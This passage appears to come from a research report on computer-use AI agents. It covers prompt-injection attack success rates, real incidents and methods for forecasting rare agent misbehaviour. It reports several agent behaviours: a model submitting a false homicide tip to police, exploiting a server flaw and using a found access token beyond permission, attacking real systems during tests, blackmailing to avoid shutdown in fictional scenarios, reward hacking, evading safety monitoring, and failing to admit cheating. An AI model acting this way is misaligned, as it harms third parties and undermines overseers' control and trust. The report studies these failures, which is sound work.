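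Newer models continue the trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give a rate. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has improved as well.

### Will the weakness disappear?

One view is that training will reduce prompt injection to a minor risk. People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, and most employees would not send a stranger their bank details because of a line printed on a receipt. A model might likewise learn to recognise whose instructions to follow. Results on screen tasks fit this view. In February 2026, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, while in September 0.07% succeeded against Fable 5.1, although the attacks in the two tests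 may not have been equally strong. Training also seems to teach more than resistance to known attacks, since Fable 5.1 resisted most attacks in browser scenarios that were absent from its training.

The opposing view is that some attack will always work as long as agents receive instructions and data through the same channel. Training makes a harmful action less likely on the histories it covers and on similar ones, but an attacker can search for page content that training didn't cover. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

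The strongest support for this view comes from coding tasks, where Gray Swan built two versions of its attacker. The first succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. The second, which trained for longer on a wider variety of attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, and in 18.21% even with probes. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically generous to the attacker, because it had trained on the scenarios it was tested on. The first version had also trained on them, so that advantage can't explain the difference.

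Human testers can miss weaknesses on a similar scale. People and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. The people found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. Adding attacks to a benchmark can also raise a model's measured attack success rate. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, after Gray Swan had added attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Part of that rise could come from the new practice of passing some requests to an older model.

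Fable 5.1 is the best evidence on the other side. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the whole system, but every success came through the older model that took over some requests, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter that decides which requests Fable 5.1 answers may have removed the attacks most likely to work, so this result is less conclusive than it looks. Gray Swan also trained its first coding attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on newer ones. If it did the same with the second, Fable 5.1 has not been tested against an attacker trained against it.

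Training has made known attacks much less effective, but one attacker's low success rate is a poor predictor of how often the next attacker will succeed. Until a model resists strong attackers that have trained directly against it, a company has reason to limit what its agent can do after reading a malicious page, for example by requiring confirmation before it makes a payment.

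## Do agents stay within what they were trained and told to do?

An agent can act harmfully even when nobody has attacked it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real killing through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. Its instructions, in an automated test, were to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. They did not tell it to mislead the police.

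### The false tip

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in a report on unintended actions by its models, that Claude Haiku had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's account. The instructions barred Haiku from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Haiku wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

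The tip did little damage. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further. If the tip had got past the spam filter, a detective might have looked for a witness who didn't exist. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

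The interface allowed Haiku to submit the form, and Haiku was competent enough to complete it, but neither fact explains why it was disposed to submit an invented statement to the police.

### Other unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Besides the false tip, the Associated Press mentions a model that submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

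Another category is exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Claude Mythos Preview did this when it couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. Models also worked around restrictions on data. Bot Mutiny reports that during a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a state agency's public dashboard. It then used the token to search the agency's database without paying the usual charge. In the remaining category, models used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for them.

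Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. For example, an expense agent would be persistent if the claims site required a receipt and it attached some other document to get past the check. The false tip doesn't fit this definition well, because nothing was preventing Haiku from finishing its task.

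Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of records searched or the share of runs affected. So the cases show that agents can behave this way in ordinary tasks, but not how often they do. Anthropic is still searching its records, and has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

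### Why did Haiku submit it?

One explanation is that the instructions had a gap. Haiku seems to have followed them quite literally. It left the name and contact fields empty, which is consistent with the ban on entering personal data, and a false tip is "destructive" only on a broad reading of the word. A developer could add form submissions to the list of banned actions, but no list can cover everything an agent might do on a random web page, so the agent also needs some sense of which permitted actions are a bad idea.

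Haiku may have treated the form as an example and filled it with the kind of thing people write in forms, without considering that someone might act on it. The reference to a description that didn't exist and the request for contact without any contact details both look like stock phrases. Anthropic also thinks Haiku was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says its view may change with further analysis.

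Haiku may also have treated the setting as unreal. A request for "example tasks" sounds like an exercise, and models in training often work on copies of websites where a submission has no effect outside the copy.

The last possibility is that the agent has learned a habit of finishing tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that reach the required end state, which for a form usually means submitting it. After thousands of rewarded submissions, an agent may become very likely to click "Submit" whenever a form is filled in, regardless of who receives it.

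A developer could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time and running the task again.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the instructions | Ban all form submissions | Haiku stops submitting forms |
| Poor judgement about consequences | Replace the police form with a harmless poll | Haiku submits both equally often |
| Setting treated as unreal | State that the website is live | Submissions fall sharply |
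| Habit of finishing | Use versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning | The later version submits more often |

An explicit ban might stop Haiku from submitting the form whatever had caused the original submission, so if the ban worked, it would only weakly support the idea that a gap in the instructions was the cause. But if Haiku submitted the form despite the ban, a gap in the instructions could not be the whole cause. Telling the model that detectives read every tip would be a poor test, because it both suggests that the site is real and spells out the consequences. A better test would vary the two separately, for example by describing the consequences while telling the model that the site is simulated.

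More than one of these explanations can be true. A habit of finishing tasks matters most when the instructions don't cover a situation, and an agent that treats a site as unreal has little reason to consider the consequences. The wording of the tip suggests poor judgement, but the tip comes from a single run. Reliable comparisons would take many runs, particularly if the behaviour is rare.

### Real systems that agents treated as simulations

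More serious incidents in 2026 provide better evidence about whether a model's view of its setting explains its actions. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, across seven runs, in which four Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A later scan of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a separate case in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Models in all these tests ran without the usual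 safeguards against cyberattacks and were assigned to break into something, so the rates don't apply to agents doing routine work such as filing expenses.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and the three models they studied in depth responded differently.

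Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief therefore explains little of what it did. Anthropic concluded that the model had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

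Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was targeting a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. This looks like a gap in the instructions, since none of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack.

An internal research model decided that it was using a complete copy of the internet, then stopped its attack when it realised that it was on the real internet. Its decision to stop seems to support the belief explanation, but may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident.

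Asking a model afterwards about its beliefs doesn't settle the matter either. Mythos 5's answers were inconsistent, and they were more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the model was told that no outside observer would see them.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The 30% figure could therefore overstate how often they would do this on a real system. It could also be accurate, if they would mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

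### Can training teach an agent to finish at any cost?

Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the assigned task, as in the earlier example of deleting text boxes to pass a check on fonts. The reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the trick, and may also make it more willing in general to do whatever gets a task marked as complete.

This could happen when agents are trained on impossible tasks. Suppose an agent attempts such a task eight times. In seven attempts it stops and says that the task can't be done, and in one it gets around a restriction and passes the automatic check. If the reward is 1 for passing the check and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Under the GRPO method described earlier, the workaround has an advantage of +2.65 and each honest stop has one of −0.38. Training therefore makes the workaround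 more likely and stopping less likely, although nobody intended either. Over many such tasks, an agent could learn the persistence that Anthropic reported in October.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that training tasks that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. When the company froze changes to its training tasks in April 2026 and reviewed them, it flagged more than 10% for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations.

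In a smaller episode in February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its work. The habit came from some training tasks that mentioned a reviewer, but it had spread to tasks that didn't. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

To test whether reward hacking can lead to dangerous behaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that could be reward-hacked. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its restrictions, attacked simulated systems and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to score well. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports a similar finding from an earlier Anthropic paper, in which an experimental model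 trained on real coding tasks went on to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so.

These experiments show that enough reward hacking can make a model willing to cause harm to finish a task. They don't show that reward hacking caused the real incidents, because the test model's training concentrated flaws that Anthropic tries to remove from normal training. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed were partly responsible for the incidents. However, it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. That is evidence against reward hacking as a direct cause of the biased reasoning, but weaker evidence about whether it caused the recklessness.

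Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, covers an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Behaviour related to reward hacking was not significantly more common than in earlier models, even though Anthropic had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The exception was when the model worked through a graphical interface, where it was moderately more over-eager, meaning that it tended to go further than the user had asked or allowed. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* mentions sending emails without permission among the behaviour in the report.

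### Does safety training carry over to screens?

Agents also seem to refuse harmful requests less reliably when they work on a screen. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the February report found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were unusually easy to misuse for harmful purposes in some computer-use tests. They sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. The report rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, but that rating covers harm caused mainly by the model's own actions, not by people who misuse it.

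Agents may refuse harmful requests less reliably when they act on screens, because the situation is so different from a conversation. In a conversation, a harmful request arrives as text, and the model can refuse in a sentence or two. If someone asks an agent to produce a threatening letter from a template, most of the work is opening a file, clicking on fields and typing names, as with any other letter. Safety training changes π(a | h), the probability of each action given the history, for histories like those in its examples. If the examples are all conversations, the model has to generalise from them to a history full of screenshots, where refusing means not making the next click.

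Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training was largely responsible because it had left out situations in which the model acts through tools. Nearly all of the training consisted of conversations, which had been enough when people mainly used the models to chat. The researchers believe that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations from general pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

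The researchers then tried to close the gap with different kinds of training data. They measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
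| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of the right action helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that explained the action worked much better. The advice conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked as well as 28 times as much text about an AI facing temptation itself. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

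So safety training in conversation can carry over to situations where the model acts, if it teaches reasons and not just refusals. Adding descriptions of tools to safety exercises also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools. So did training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

Anthropic has used these methods, along with other improvements, in its released models. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has achieved a perfect score on the company's test for blackmail and similar behaviour. But a perfect score evidently doesn't mean that a model will behave well in a different situation, since Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were too willing to help with harmful requests on a screen.

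Haiku's score is especially weak evidence because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to those in the test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. They now advise against relying on such training because it can correct the behavior a test measures without fixing the wider problem.

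Anthropic also describes new kinds of misbehaviour in later simulated deployments, where agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on someone else's behalf. These results don't measure misuse through a graphical interface, so they can't show whether newer models still have the weakness reported in February. A researcher could test this by giving an agent the same harmful requests in conversation and on a screen, then comparing how often it refuses.

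### How much models differ

Models differ in how readily they break rules to finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute measured this in its cybersecurity tests, where it defined cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model took to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least occasionally, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

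Anthropic found a wider gap among its own models in the simulated incident, where the rate was about 80% for Claude Mythos 5 and 30% for the two newer models. Knowing who developed a model is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour. The two sets of rates aren't comparable because the tasks were different. Both also come from cybersecurity tasks, so the rates for ordinary office work on a screen could be quite different.

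These differences are easy to miss in ordinary benchmarks, which mostly score the final result. In the OSWorld speed tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra at a much lower cost, but neither the scores nor the costs show how often either agent broke a rule. A company choosing an agent for its expense claims would have to test for that separately.

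## Can an agent's actions be predicted before it runs?

A company about to let an agent file expense claims might want to know several things about it. The simplest is its success rate, the share of claims it will file correctly. The company might also ask how the agent tends to work, such as whether it checks a form before submitting it, or what it will do next on a particular screen. It might also ask whether the agent will ever do something rare and harmful, such as inventing a receipt number. The company can infer little about one of these from another. For example, an agent that files 99% of claims correctly might or might not invent receipt numbers in the remaining 1%.

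A researcher could try to predict an agent's actions from its training data, from the probabilities the trained model assigns to possible actions, or from earlier test runs. So far, the trained model and earlier runs have been much more useful than the training data.

### Success rates from cheaper tests

Testing an agent in full is expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 on one benchmark of long computer tasks at about $4,000. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predict agents' scores from questions that need no agent at all. They draw the questions from 19 ordinary tests of skills such as reasoning, following instructions and reading images. Using models whose agent scores they already know, they pick the 100 questions that track those scores best and fit a formula:

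predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Each x is a new model's score on one question, and each w is that question's weight. To test the method on 14 models, researchers left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and ranked 84% of model pairs correctly, for less than 1% of the cost of a full test.

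None of the four benchmarks they predicted involves controlling a graphical interface. Three are about software engineering, and the fourth, GAIA, consists of research questions that may require browsing the web.

The best questions can also differ from the work they help predict. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks, consists of fixing bugs from written descriptions, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict scores on it test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already handle the coding questions, so visual puzzles separate them better. The formula therefore relies on a pattern among current models, which a developer could break by training a model heavily for one kind of task. Results on a familiar test can be misleading for a specialised agent, as with EvoCUA, which almost matched GPT-5.4 on OSWorld but fell far behind on invented software.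 Song and colleagues accept that errors may grow for models built or trained differently, and recommend regularly updating the set of comparison models.

For computer use, Aggarwal and colleagues predict the result of a whole benchmark from part of it, so the agent still has to run. They looked for the smallest set of tasks that would rank agents almost the same way as the full benchmark, including agents not used to choose the tasks. On OSWorld, 50 of 295 tasks were enough. On CUA-World, which has long tasks, 26 of 143 were enough, but on OSWorld 2.0 they needed 52 of 63.

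### Agent Behavior Maps

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compare agents without having them choose actions or operate any software. They take recorded trajectories, which can come from any agent. At each step, they give a model the recorded history and calculate the probability it assigns to the action that came next in the recording. The logarithm of this probability is the action's log-likelihood.

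Some models give recorded actions lower probabilities overall. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract each model's average log-likelihood from its log-likelihood for each action. The adjusted values show which actions are more or less likely than average under that model. The distance D between two models is the square root of the average squared difference between their adjusted values.

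Suppose a recording of an expense claim has three actions, and two models give them the probabilities below. Each action is on a different screen, so a model's three probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

| Recorded action | Model A: probability | Model A: log | Model A: adjusted | Model B: probability | Model B: log | Model B: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the receipt | 0.80 | −0.22 | +0.69 | 0.40 | −0.92 | +0.69 |
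| Scroll up to check | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.39 |
| Click "Submit" | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 0.40 | −0.92 | +0.69 |
| Average | | −0.92 | 0 | | −1.61 | 0 |

The adjusted values differ by 0, 1.39 and −1.39, so

D = √((0² + 1.39² + 1.39²) / 3) = 1.13

Both models are likely to attach the receipt, but B is much less likely than A to check the form and more likely to submit it. If B had given every action half of A's probability, the distance would have been zero.

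The distance is meant to stand in for a quantity that normally requires running the agents, the Kullback–Leibler divergence K between their trajectories. To measure K, a researcher runs one agent many times and works out how much more probable each run was under that agent's policy than under the other's. K is the average logarithm of this ratio. The computer's factors in a trajectory's probability are the same for both agents, so they cancel. For trajectories of T steps, the map's estimate is

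K ≈ (T / 2) × D²

Fujikawa and colleagues prove a limit on the error of this estimate, leaving aside the error from having only a finite number of recordings:

error ≤ ε³T/6 + λTε²/2 + μ²/(2T)

Here ε is the largest difference between the two models' log-likelihoods for any action, and μ is the average difference between their total log-likelihoods for a recording. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the recordings are from what the agents would do themselves. The last term comes from subtracting the averages.

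The guarantee is useful only for agents that act almost alike. For 20-step trajectories with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0, if the models' probabilities never differ by more than about 10% (ε = 0.1), K is at most 0.1 and the error is at most 0.013. If the probabilities can differ about sevenfold (ε = 2), K could be as high as 40 and the error could reach 31. The toy models' probabilities of checking the form differ eightfold, so the guarantee is almost useless for them.

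In practice, the map performs better than it is guaranteed to. Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models, measured K for all 28 pairs and compared the results with the map's estimates. The estimates were too high by a median factor of 7.5, but they put the pairs in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.95). They are therefore more useful for finding which agents are most alike than for measuring how much two agents differ.

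### What the map predicted for 100 models

In the main experiment, the researchers placed 100 models on a map built from 500 recordings of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They predicted each model's success rate on new tasks from its position and the success rates of the other 99. One method averaged the success rates of the model's nearest neighbours on the map. The other, ridge regression, fitted a linear formula while penalising large weights. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates.

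| Tasks | Model size alone | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Ridge regression and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (other text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In the game used for the map, nearest neighbours predicted success much better than size did. On MiniWoB++, the only web tasks in the experiment, nearest neighbours did worst of all the methods in the table. Ridge regression did better there but was still less accurate than size, and combining it with size was no better than using size alone. These results are weak support for using the method on computer-use agents, although a map built from recordings of people or agents using websites might predict success on web tasks better.

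The map predicted style more evenly. On all four sets of tasks, a model's five nearest neighbours took more similar actions than the average pair of models did. On MiniWoB++, these neighbours were more likely than models of similar size to make the same first move as the model. In one ALFWorld task, Gemma4-31b, its five nearest neighbours and the five models closest to it in size all succeeded, but four of the neighbours took the same short route as Gemma, while three of the models of similar size took longer ones. The resemblance faded by about the 30th neighbour. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the differences could be variation between runs.

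The map can also help predict the effect of a new harness. The researchers measured how a model's position moved when they added one component, such as a step for written reasoning. They then summed two of these movements to predict the model's position with both components. On one set of customer-service tasks, the predicted and actual movements pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The match was weaker on ALFWorld, with a median cosine of 0.63.

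All these predictions start from the trained model. The map can't show what a model will do before training, or which training examples made it skip a check. It also requires the probabilities the model assigns to actions that someone else chose. Many commercial services don't provide these, so the study covered only models with public weights.

### Recognising a style and predicting the next action

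The way an agent acts on websites can identify the model behind it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models do research on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and timing. A classifier then predicted which model had produced each session. Its scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

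Timing was the strongest clue, and it partly reflects how fast a model's server responds. When the researchers added random delays and retrained the classifier, it relied more on what the agents clicked and typed and regained most of its accuracy. A new harness was a much bigger obstacle. A classifier trained on sessions from one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both restored most of the performance. A company that learns an agent's habits in one product therefore can't assume the same model will have them in another.

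Someone who has the model and the exact history can easily predict the next action by running the model once and reading its probabilities. But nobody knows in advance exactly what a website will show, and each action changes the screens that follow, so predicting a whole trajectory this way soon requires running the software the agent uses.

An agent's earlier runs can give a rougher forecast of its actions. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 practice machines. A language model sorted the agent's actions and their results into broad categories, and an algorithm turned these into a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each situation to the next. In one example, the agent used a weakness immediately after finding it 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. With only 20 runs, such an estimate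 could easily be off by ten percentage points. An action that occurs in 1% of runs would probably be missing from the chain, since the chance that it occurs in none of the 20 is 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

### Tracing actions to training data

If developers could trace an unwanted click to the examples that taught it, they might be able to spot similar examples before training the next model. The usual tools compare gradients, which show the direction in which training moves a model's parameters. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which adapts such methods to reinforcement learning, builds on one called TracIn. Its score for a training example can be written as

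score = Σ η × (g_target · g_example)

The sum runs over the training updates that used the example. g_example is the direction in which the example pushed the parameters, g_target is the direction that would make the behaviour more likely, and η is the size of the update. A high score means the example pushed the parameters towards the behaviour.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested methods of this kind on a behaviour with a known cause. After a short warm-up, a small text model was trained with reinforcement learning in which some of its early attempts earned a bonus if they contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". It learned to produce this word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the attempts that earned the bonus and retraining cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the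 same number of random attempts changed nothing. The attempts that earned the bonus clearly contributed to the behaviour, so a good tracing method should have found them.

The methods found these attempts at more than four times the rate of chance, but a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps by gradient size did about as well. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, which also made gradients larger, so the methods were mostly finding the steps where the model had learned anything at all. When Nautiyal looked for the individual attempts responsible, the results changed between training runs, and even when the same saved model generated new answers.

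More encouragingly, the gradient for the nonsense word alone pointed in the expected direction in all three training runs, but this signal disappeared in the gradient for a whole response. The same could happen with computer-use agents, whose responses often contain far more reasoning than action.

The experiment's three models were trained with identical settings except for the random seed, but they produced the trained word in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. Someone who knew the rewards and settings could have predicted that the behaviour would appear, but not how often.

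No published study appears to have traced a computer-use agent's clicks to individual training examples. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) and *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) trace an agent's action to earlier steps in the same run. This could show that an email led to a payment, but not why the model tended to follow the email's instructions. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) identifies which regions of the screen influenced an agent's click. The closest work is in robotics, where *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much individual demonstrations influenced a robot's actions and performance.

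### What a clean record can rule out

A company might run its agent 1,000 times, see no invented receipts and conclude that the agent doesn't invent them. If the true probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent never takes a certain action in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the action's rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without the action, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 3,000 in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million such runs. At $0.71 each, the cost of a short OSWorld task for GPT-6 Astra at one setting, they would cost about $2.1 million. The count would also have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

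### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test prompt by estimating the probability that it produces the behaviour, either directly from the model's probabilities or by sampling many answers. A prompt with a probability of 1% will usually look safe in a single try, but it is far more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

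They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts, p, rises in a regular way as the set gets larger. Each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, −log p shrinks by about the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 3.1 for 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%.

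Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and came within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on requests for dangerous information. They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to be a medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability that the model would pick the bad answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 0.05. But a model might act differently when it controls a mouse and a real account than when it answers multiple-choice questions, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

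*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a rare harmful answer to a single prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer is weighted by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with between a tenth and a twentieth of the samples.

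Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train an altered copy of the model and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the event, so they don't need an altered model.

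These methods would be harder to use on computer-use agents. The correction p/q for a whole trajectory is the product of the corrections for each step, so small differences between the original and altered models compound. After hundreds of steps, a few runs could dominate the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues report this problem even for text. They tested only small text models and held the prompt fixed, but a website can respond differently each time.

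OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted the misbehaviour. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did beat that assumption in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed by at least half.

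Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

Simulating tools is harder because their responses depend on the state of other systems. The researchers had a language model imitate tool responses for coding agents at OpenAI. When that model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, another model could hardly tell the simulation from a real run. Simulating a screen agent would also require believable screenshots after every click, which the researchers didn't attempt.

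Simulated deployments built from real conversations are also harder to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of runs from every group of ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations. If agents behave differently when they think a situation isn't real, clean runs in an obvious test are weaker evidence of how they will behave in real work.

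### When the mix of tasks changes

All these estimates depend on which tasks the agent receives. If a share m of its tasks is of a certain kind, and the agent misbehaves on that kind with probability p, its overall rate is

r = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …

Suppose an agent invents a receipt number in 1% of expense claims with a missing receipt and never does so otherwise. If one claim in 1,000 lacks a receipt, the agent invents a number in one claim in 100,000. Then a train company stops emailing receipts, and 20% of claims lack one. The agent now invents a number in one claim in 500, which is 200 times as often, although the model hasn't changed. Even 1,000 clean runs before the change would have been little help in predicting this, because only about one of them would have involved a missing receipt.

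The 3/n bound assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as the test runs, and Jones and colleagues make the same assumption about prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this.

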